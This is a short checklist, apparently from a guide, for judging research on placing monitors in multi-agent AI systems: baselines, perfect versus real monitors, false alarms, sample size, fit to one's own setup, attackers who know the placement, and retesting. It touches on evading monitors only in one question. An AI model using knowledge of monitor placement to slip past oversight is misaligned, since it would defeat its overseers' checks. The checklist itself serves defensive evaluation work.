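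- **Comparison.** How did random, most-linked and best-possible placements do with the same number of monitors? With a small system, check what a percentage budget means in whole monitors.
- **Monitors.** Do the results come from real monitors or assume perfect ones? Look for the result with a monitor everywhere, since no placement of the same monitor is likely to do much better.
- **False alarms.** How much did accuracy fall on tasks without faults?
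- **Sample size.** How many separate tasks were there, and did each placement face the same faults? Be suspicious of a ranking based on three runs.
- **Fit.** Are the tested agents similar to yours in number, model and how they divide information?
- **Attackers.** What happened when the attacker knew the placement?
- **Upkeep.** Which changes to the agents, links or models require a new test, and who is responsible for running it?
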